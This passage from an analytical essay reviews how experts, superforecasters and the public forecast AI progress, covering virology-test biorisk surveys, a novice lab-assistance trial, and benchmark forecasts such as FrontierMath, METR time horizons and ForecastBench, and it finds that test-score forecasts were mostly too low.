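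The survey asked when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists, which is a higher bar than outperforming the average virologist. Both experts and superforecasters expected this to happen in 2030 at the earliest, and the median participant said after 2030. The institute's summary doesn't give a separate year for each group. Most participants expected AI to reach the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. The institute thinks AI has probably also reached a second of these abilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

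### What participants could have known

Participants could not have looked up the answer. SecureBio was testing AI systems during the survey, but participants didn't know this, and SecureBio didn't publish its results until April. The comparison with teams came even later. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers made that comparison because the survey had linked team-level performance to a much higher risk.

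Accounts of the study differ on whether AI had already met the bar when people answered. According to TIME, it had, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a short memo on the study, states that AI met it in the months after the survey. Both accounts are defensible because OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it to the public until April. A model at or near the required level therefore probably existed while the survey was open, but few people could have tested it.

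Epoch AI notes that when OpenAI announced o3, it reported a score of 24% on the FrontierMath benchmark, where the previous record was 2%. AI had also overtaken human experts on most public biology benchmarks, after mostly trailing them in early 2023. A forecaster who knew this could reasonably have guessed that AI was already close to the best virologists on the new test. However, SecureBio had designed the test to be much harder than the older ones and to require knowledge that is seldom written down, so strong scores on textbook questions were only moderate evidence of how well AI would do on it.

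A median date after 2030 also doesn't mean that participants thought an earlier date was impossible. Someone who gave 2025 a 10% chance could have had the same median as someone who gave it 0.1%, but the result should have surprised the second person far more.

### Not knowing the level and underestimating the change

To estimate when AI will pass a group of people on a test, a forecaster needs three numbers: the score to beat, AI's current score and its rate of improvement. If progress is steady, the wait is:

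(score to beat − current score) / yearly improvement

In an invented example, the best team scores 40% on a virology test, AI scores 36%, and AI gains six points a year. A forecaster who is wrong about any one of these three numbers can arrive at the same wrong date for when AI will match the team.

| Forecaster's mistake | Team's score | AI's score now | Yearly gain | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
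| None | 40% | 36% | 6 points | 8 months |
| Thinks AI is worse than it is | 40% | 10% | 6 points | 5 years |
| Thinks virologists are better than they are | 66% | 36% | 6 points | 5 years |
| Thinks AI is improving more slowly than it is | 40% | 36% | 0.8 points | 5 years |

At the start of 2025, the last three forecasters would all have predicted 2030, but only the last one underestimated change. The second had the right rate of progress but the wrong starting point, and the third forecaster's error was about people rather than AI.

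The third mistake may have been to overestimate human experts. Few people would guess that virologists with internet access get fewer than a quarter of the questions in their own specialties right. The researchers had not yet measured how teams performed, so participants had to estimate that as well. Many may have assumed that a team of top virologists would score 70% or 80%, which would have made their predicted dates years later.

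Later scores suggest that misjudging the rate of progress was the smallest part of the participants' error. In April 2026 SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, the highest score SecureBio had recorded. It was the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outperform every human expert who had taken the test. But its score was only about eight points higher than o3's a year earlier, whereas the record on the MATH benchmark had risen by 43 points in fifteen months. Someone who knew in early 2025 that AI was close to the best team would have given a date after 2030 only if they expected almost no progress, and it is hard to believe that most participants expected that.

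The two kinds of error can overlap, because a false belief about the present can come from underestimating past change. Suppose a biologist tried a chatbot in early 2023, found it useless for laboratory work, and assumed two years later that it had improved only a little. The biologist would be wrong about the current level, but only because they underestimated how much AI had changed since 2023. A forecaster who had never thought about AI could arrive at the same low number by guessing, but that would be a different mistake.

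The simplest way to separate these errors is to ask forecasters to estimate the current score before they predict future ones. Another is to tell them the current score and see how much they change their forecasts. The XPT offers a similar comparison, since superforecasters had months to hear about Minerva and their final MATH forecasts were still too low. The virology survey includes no forecasts made after the scores came out, so it is weaker evidence of a bias toward no change than the final MATH forecasts, even though the predicted date was wrong by five years or more.

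### Forecasts of risk if AI had the ability

The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. Superforecasters gave similar answers. In a related analysis, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reports that the estimated yearly risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0% assuming a dangerous AI capability, again with similar medians from experts and superforecasters.

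These forecasts put a rough limit on how likely participants thought the ability was. A person's overall estimate of the risk should be the average of the risks with and without the ability, weighted by how likely the ability is. If the overall risk is 0.3% and the risk with the ability is 1.5%, the ability can't be more than 20% likely, even if there is no risk without it. If the risk without it is 0.2%, the chance of the ability is (0.3 − 0.2) / (1.5 − 0.2), or about 8%. So a consistent expert who gave both median answers thought AI was unlikely to match the virologists by early 2026. The limit is only rough because the medians may come from different people and many people's probabilities are not consistent.

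Participants thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

TIME reported in July 2025 that the institute planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as they had predicted. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a later survey by the institute that partly answers this question. It asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028. By then the virology scores had been public for months. The median estimate was 0.3%, but it should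 have been near 1.5% if the first panel's reasoning was right and the second panel accepted it.

The second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised its estimate slightly. Its participants may not have heard about the test results, or new safeguards may have reassured them. Anthropic, for example, had introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. People may also overstate the importance of a single ability when a question asks them to imagine it, then see it as less important when the real test result arrives.

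### Test scores and practical help

Ho and Berg argued in June 2025 that a low score on such tests is reassuring, but a high score is hard to interpret. The tests don't measure whether someone can do physical work or get access to a laboratory. Other forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in this area. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and related risks to "high" in 2025, and OpenAI did so that year. But forecasters overestimated AI's effect in the experiment that provides the strongest evidence about practical help.

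Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks without human guidance. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use leading AI models, including o3. Five people in the internet-only group completed all three core tasks, compared with four in the AI group.

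So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish. These results suggest that AI helped somewhat, but much less than its test scores might have led people to expect.

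Experts wrote the virology test's questions and included the details that an expert would think to mention. A beginner may not know what to ask or recognize a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and people who used AI more did not do better on the one task where the researchers could compare use with performance. People with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

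Parry and colleagues had asked their forecasters to predict these results before anyone knew them:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The virologists' forecast for the AI group was about 35 points too high. About 23 points of that error came from overestimating how well beginners would do without AI, and only about 11 from overestimating the effect of AI. Superforecasters were nearly right about beginners without AI, and most of their 11-point error came from expecting AI to help. The virologists knew the work best but seem to have forgotten how hard it is to learn. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, so the ranking could be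 partly luck.

As with green hydrogen and carbon capture, superforecasters predicted a smaller effect than the experts did and were closer to the actual result. But they still expected AI to double the success rate, which people who generally assume that AI changes little would not predict. Forecasters had underestimated AI's test scores, but they overestimated what beginners could do with it. Some may have heard about the high scores by then and assumed that AI would also be helpful in practice.

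After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The forecasters also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast of the success rate in the group with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They knew the 2025 success rate when they made these forecasts, so a wrong starting point wouldn't explain the error if a repeat of the trial finds a much higher rate.

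## The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

Participants in the virology survey had to guess how well AI was already doing, but the Forecasting Research Institute shows LEAP panelists past figures with each question. A little over a year after the first LEAP survey, AI had still far exceeded the panel's forecasts for difficult mathematics and programming, and it was on course to exceed them for long software tasks. Not knowing how well AI was already doing is a weaker explanation for the panel's low forecasts, since the panelists had seen past figures.

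### How the panel works

The institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. It sends panelists five or six questions about once a month, in rounds it calls waves. Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

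Experts earn $2,000 a year for answering every question and superforecasters earn $1,000, with extra prizes for accuracy. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on a survey and the median expert spent 44. People spend less time on most surveys, but the median expert still had less than ten minutes per question, and the XPT required far more of its participants.

The experts who accepted the invitation were not representative of everyone invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18%. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups to correct for this, the results hardly changed.

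For a yes-or-no question, panelists give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give their 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile. A single result above a forecaster's 75th percentile is not very surprising. These percentiles also don't show whether the forecaster gave a result that high a 20% chance or thought it nearly impossible. The XPT was better in this respect because it collected 95th percentiles.

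The three numbers do make it possible to separate uncertainty from disagreement. If you pool everyone's distributions into one, its variance (a measure of spread) has two parts:

total variance = average variance of each person's forecast + variance of the people's means

Across the questions in the first three waves, 49% of the variation came from the first part and 51% from the second. The median expert is therefore a poor guide to any particular expert. For example, a quarter of experts gave a median forecast that people will use generative AI in 9% or less of American work hours in 2030, while another quarter gave 30% or more.

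The panel expected AI to keep advancing. The median expert predicted that by 2030 AI's share of American electricity use would be about seven times what it was when the panel began, and that driverless cars would provide 20% of ride-hailing trips, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. But some forecasts amounted to no change. Experts expected newcomers with at most a year of experience to make up about 7% of hires at the largest technology companies until 2040, roughly the current share. Superforecasters expected more of a recovery, to 10%.

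Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who noticed the two-year wait in the Millennium Prize rules, also explained his ride-hailing forecast to the Forecasting Research Institute. He assumed that the driverless share would double every year, from 0.27% to 2.2% by 2027 and 17.3% by 2030. He thought that city-by-city regulation and the need to build the cars would hold the technology back. The median expert forecast for 2027 was 7.3%, more than three times his. Mayland still predicted eightfold growth in three years, so a superforecaster can give a lower forecast than the experts without assuming that things will stay the same.

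### A question about slow and rapid progress

In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance of being the closest to reality.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that the survey had asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario when looking back from the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The two can differ, since a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

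Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and thinks that 80% of panelists would choose "rapid" if it happened and 15% if it didn't. The institute scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average share, 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 15, or 21.5%. That is more than twice the 10% chance the expert gives rapid progress. Hardly anyone would do this arithmetic during a survey, and titotal suspected that many panelists had given their own probabilities instead. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The 23% is therefore hard to interpret either as a probability or as a predicted share.

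The institute corrected its report, which now gives the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, its research director, defended the format because the institute can count votes in 2030, whereas nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress". He said that asking about the panel also stops a stubborn panelist's private definition of "rapid" from deciding the answer. He added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings, so the error had no large effect on them. titotal accepted that this was one question out of 18, but recommended also asking panelists directly for their own probabilities.

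Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected to the slow scenario. Even that scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while the Metaculus community did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Offering this as the slowest future may have led panelists to expect more progress than they otherwise would have. If so, the question made the panel look more optimistic about AI than it was, and this effect could not explain forecasts that were too low.

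### FrontierMath

Questions about test scores avoid most of these problems because the answer is a published number. In the first wave, panelists forecast the record score on FrontierMath, the benchmark of very hard math problems that some of them later cited when forecasting the Millennium Prize. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a set of 300 questions, ranging from advanced undergraduate level to problems that Fields Medal-winning mathematicians find challenging. Epoch AI invited about forty outstanding mathematics undergraduates and specialists to try 23 of them. They worked in eight teams for four and a half hours, with internet access. A small OpenAI model, o4-mini, beat the average team but solved fewer problems than all the teams combined.

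The median expert predicted a record of 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. About 23% of experts gave a median forecast of at least 90% for 2030. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters mostly agreed with experts on the early questions, but expected slightly less progress where they differed.

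The record reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI passed Todd's 2026 forecast a year early and the median expert's 2030 forecast more than four years early. Even the 23% of experts who predicted near-perfect scores by 2030 may have expected them years too late.

The score at the end of 2025 was not very hard to predict. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a separate survey in which the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Predicting the next nine months was much harder. The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted for the end of 2026 by assuming that the gain in 2025 would repeat. That gain depends on whether the forecaster measures it from the record just before or just after OpenAI announced o3.

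| Score taken as the start of 2025 | Trend in percentage points | Trend in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, just before o3 | 79% | 96% |
| 24%, just after o3 | 57% | 60% |

Three of the four forecasts are well below the 94% that AI had already reached by September. The accurate one depends on using log-odds and on treating o3's score as part of the progress made in 2025, and it isn't obvious why a forecaster should have made both choices. So the panel's error was not just a failure to continue an obvious trend. But all four figures are far above 32%, and 32% was itself an optimistic forecast by the panel's standards. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to the panelists, who answered in the summer of 2025 and had to estimate that year's gain before it was complete.)

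### LiveCodeBench Pro

In the fourth wave, from November 20 to December 20, 2025, panelists forecast the record score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That score matched the median 2030 forecast about five years early, and the 2026 record can't be lower than it.

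A reader of the institute's post replied that the result was less dramatic than it looked. The hard section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five of them to score 33%. When the institute asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 added only two problems to those that some AI could solve.

The small number of problems also makes the experts' forecast easier to understand. If the best model has solved one of 15 problems, or 7%, a forecast of 14% for a year later means that the experts expect the best model at that time to have solved about two.

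GPT-5.2's record score of five out of 15 was only modest evidence that the experts' forecast was too low, because it could have been luck. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would have about a 5% chance of getting at least five out of 15 right. If ten equally good models took the test independently, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one of them got five or more.

Todd gives the record at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15. A model with a true success rate of 14% would do that well less than once in 2,000 tries. Todd's own forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%. That was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but still less than half of what AI had already achieved at the start of that year.

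Superforecasters disagreed strongly about the long run. A quarter of them gave medians of at least 60% for 2030, nearly twice the median expert's forecast. A panel's median forecast can be badly wrong even when many of its members are much closer to the outcome.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures what they can do by how long the same work takes people. It gives AI models software tasks that range from very short to very long, and records how long human experts need for each one. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. A model with a three-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes an expert three hours.

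This measure has no maximum score, so it avoids the problems that percentages cause near 100%. Forecasters can describe steady growth by how long the horizon takes to double.

The record was 1.5 hours when the eighth wave opened on April 20, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

| | Record at the end of 2026 | Date for eight-hour tasks |
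|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the record had passed the public's year-end forecast and come close to the other two. The experts' forecast allowed for a further rise of only about 10% in the remaining seven and a half months. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours was on track.

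All three groups predicted rapid change. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for 2026 both imply a doubling about every seven months, and the public's implies one about every eight. A group could arrive at either rate by continuing a trend. The forecasts looked too low almost at once because a single new model delivered roughly eight months' worth of the expected progress.

The experts' date of 2030 for eight-hour tasks is harder to explain. If the record stood at 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours around September 2027. For it to take until 2030, the doubling time would have to lengthen to between two and a half and three years. The superforecasters' predictions imply a milder slowdown, to a doubling every 10 to 20 months. The medians in the two columns may come from different people, and some experts may have expected METR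 to run out of long tasks or stop testing. But many experts seem to have expected the trend to continue for a few months and weaken soon afterward.

### Superforecasters became more optimistic

The eighth wave also repeated a question from the first. Panelists had to place AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10.

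| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters raised their estimates almost twice as much as experts did, which halved the gap between the two groups. In 2025, the most common choice among superforecasters for the most likely outcome was "technology of the decade", at 38%. By 2026 it was "technology of the century", at 43%.

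These averages hide a lot of movement in both directions. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Overall, the results suggest only a slight shift in opinion.

By the spring of 2026, superforecasters also expected some milestones sooner than experts did. Their date for eight-hour tasks was two years earlier. Both groups also forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all desk work, for no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it did happen, superforecasters expected it around 2047 and experts around 2050. In the 2022 tournament, which used a different definition, superforecasters' median date had been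 14 years later than AI experts'.

Superforecasters had not become more optimistic than experts on every subject. In the fourth wave, a few months earlier, experts tended to expect more progress wherever the two groups disagreed. But a fixed habit of expecting little change should have kept superforecasters' predictions below the experts', and by 2026 they were no longer consistently lower.

### When will AI match superforecasters?

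Superforecasters also predicted the earliest date for AI to outperform them at forecasting. In the fifth wave, whose results appeared in February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, its benchmark for predicting real events. Good Judgment reports that the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recounts an earlier podcast on which Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

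The superforecasters predicted an early date partly because several of them thought the test favored machines. Many questions were about weather, sports and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgment. Developers could also enter many systems, and one respondent said that sooner or later one would beat the score by chance. Another, however, expected the last part of the improvement to be "brutally hard" because it required good calibration on many odd kinds of question.

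In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated by a program and are about figures such as share prices. Market questions come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters were still almost 50% more accurate than the best AI on market questions in February. By July, according to the institute, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on these questions.

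The claim of parity is based on a statistical test that found no clear difference. If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one between them would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and the institute said only that parity was likely.

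Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026). The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the institute kept comparing those forecasts with ones from newer AI systems on different questions, using a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The human forecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely revised their answers, although the Good Judgment Project had found that teams do better than individuals.

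The AI systems may also have been copying market prices. In earlier tests, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, which is close to repeating them. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the leaderboard, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were given, and that none demonstrably did better. Matching the superforecasters on market questions may therefore require less skill than it seems.

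Good Judgment gives steadiness as an example of what machines lack. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders shifted toward expecting the US central bank to stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, because the central bank had given no such signal, and they were right. Good Judgment calls this discipline in the face of dramatic news. The same discipline would make forecasts less accurate in a field where dramatic news is often a good guide to what comes next.

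In a separate series of contests on Metaculus, professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of an old human score. Good Judgment had praised these contests for keeping the comparison current, and noted that the professionals had won all of them by a large margin. In the spring contest, 173 AI systems, or bots, competed on 297 scored questions (Metaculus, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of the ten-bot team against a team of ten professionals. A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

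| Contest | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores got worse for two quarters and then improved by nearly 19 points in less than a year. Someone extrapolating from the first four contests would have concluded that AI was falling behind. The gap in the summer of 2026 was so small that chance alone would produce one at least as large about 93% of the time. Individual professionals kept a slight advantage, with four finishing ahead of every bot.

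Some forecasters changed their minds as the results came in. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He had doubted that the models could produce insights near the limits of human knowledge, but their solutions to open mathematical problems persuaded him otherwise. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters. In July 2026, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander expected parity within about six months. By November he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equaled or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

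A near tie in 2026 is compatible with the superforecasters' date of 2028, because the LEAP question was about when AI would beat their score, and nobody has clearly shown that it has. A near tie fits less well with the experts' date of 2030 and very badly with Silver's estimate of 10 to 15 years. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in the fall of 2026, which would address the complaint about the old ones. Good Judgment expects the new predictions to become outdated too unless the institute also lets superforecasters work in teams and update their forecasts.

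### Todd's comparison of the groups

In October 2026 Todd compared how well different groups had predicted the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that the leaders of AI companies had been somewhat too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what these leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Demis Hassabis's statement about the Millennium Prize fits this rule, since it was only a couple of months too early.

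| Measure | Forecasts for the end of 2026 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Experts 14%, Todd 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Public 3 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

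The revenue forecast was only modestly too low, and Todd's own prediction of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may turn out to have been too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment. Forecasts of AI's wider effects were much more accurate than forecasts of its performance in tests, which had the largest errors.

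Of the five formal forecasts that Todd reviewed, three were within his stated range and two were much too low. He says he erred partly because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024 and he didn't know whether this would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also says he underestimated gains from low scores. When a score doubles at a steady pace, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like one from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

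One of the misses in his comparison may have nothing to do with expecting too little change. Most panelists thought workers would use generative AI for about 4% of their work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But the institute had told them the share was 2% in November 2024, based on a paper whose researchers later revised the estimate to around 4.1%. The panelists had therefore expected the share to double. If the later figures are comparable, it rose by only about 40%, so the panelists overestimated the growth, and their forecast was too low only because they started from the wrong number.

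Todd's ranking of experts above superforecasters is less well supported than his conclusion that both groups' forecasts were too low. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups largely agreed, and the superforecasters' median forecast for METR's time horizon was slightly higher than the experts'. Company leaders are even harder to rank because they did not answer the same questions. They mostly made vague public statements, which are easier to count as nearly right.

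The timing of the comparison also made low forecasts easier to detect than high ones. A record score can't fall, so a forecast of 14% for the end of 2026 can be proven too low in the first week of January, while a forecast that is too high can't be proven wrong until the year is over. A simple count of misses made early is therefore misleading, because it will include a disproportionate number of low forecasts, but this can't account for errors as large as those on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro.

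A full accuracy report on LEAP would avoid this by waiting for each deadline and including the questions on which little happened. The Forecasting Research Institute has said it wants to identify the panel's most accurate members and study what they believe, but no such report seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Some questions will take much longer to settle. In the ninth wave, for example, panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

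## AI forecasts that were accurate or too fast

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI. Respondents to a survey at the end of 2024 predicted some of AI's 2025 test scores almost exactly. A few months later, dozens of experts predicted that AI would speed up a group of programmers, but it slowed them down.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and had 421 participants. They forecast the record scores on five benchmarks, AI companies' revenue, OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were, and public concern about technology.

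The respondents were very different from superforecasters. Most came through social media and a newsletter, and nobody checked their forecasting records, although a few were well-known forecasters. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median date of 2060 for a much less capable system.

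| Benchmark | Tasks | Record given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard math problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

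(On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that a system starts with, and 1 is the score of an expert's solution.)

Respondents' forecasts were nearly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, a no-change forecast would have been 26 to 48 points too low, while the respondents' largest error was 20 points.

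The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because two errors canceled out. OpenAI announced o3 and its score of 24% while the survey was open, after roughly a third of respondents had answered, judging by the rankings in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and AI had passed it before 2025 began. The median forecast made afterward was about 10 points too high. Even people who expected rapid progress badly underestimated it in mathematics until they saw a new result, and then they overcorrected slightly.

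The survey gave respondents an outdated Cybench record of 35%, because the organizers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured a score of 45%. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points, to 62%. The same gain from 45% would have brought them to 72%, so about half of their 20-point error came from the wrong starting point. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny.

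Forecasters who were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified had sensible reasons, since companies were competing hard on this benchmark and scores on other tests had often risen quickly once they passed the halfway point. Epoch AI still finds it slightly puzzling that the record stopped near 81%, because models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 ranges (81%) contained the result. This looks like excellent calibration, but all the ranges concerned the same five results, so a surprise on one more benchmark could have changed the figure a lot. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected them later.

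Forecasts of AI's wider effects were worse:

| Question | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to "medium" | "low" | 60% | Yes |
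| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk rating to "medium" | "low" | 65% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating of biological and related risks to "high" | "medium" | 30% | Yes |

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because, as with Cybench, it started from an old figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion if applied to $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, so the outdated figure and the underestimate of growth contributed about equally to the error.

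On the three risk ratings, the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Three questions are too few to say much about skill, and the question on biological risks had an untidy ending. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues thought at the time that this would leave the question without an answer. Epoch AI later counted it as a "yes". (A fourth question, about AI's ability to persuade people, has no answer because OpenAI stopped rating that risk.)

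Respondents expected public concern to more than quadruple, but it rose by about 40%. Epoch AI suspects many people chose a round number without much thought. Others expected job losses and worries about safety to make AI a leading political issue within the year.

### The Metaculus tournament

A larger set of questions comes from a tournament on AI progress that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. They fell into four categories: benchmark records, computing power, the number of papers published in various branches of machine learning, and economic indicators such as the value of technology companies.

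An analysis published by the grant-maker looked for bias by checking where results fell in the forecasts' percentiles. Results should be spread evenly across the percentiles if the forecasts are well calibrated, and cluster at high percentiles if the crowd expects too little progress. Where a lower number means better AI, the analysis reversed the scale so that a high percentile always meant more progress than expected.

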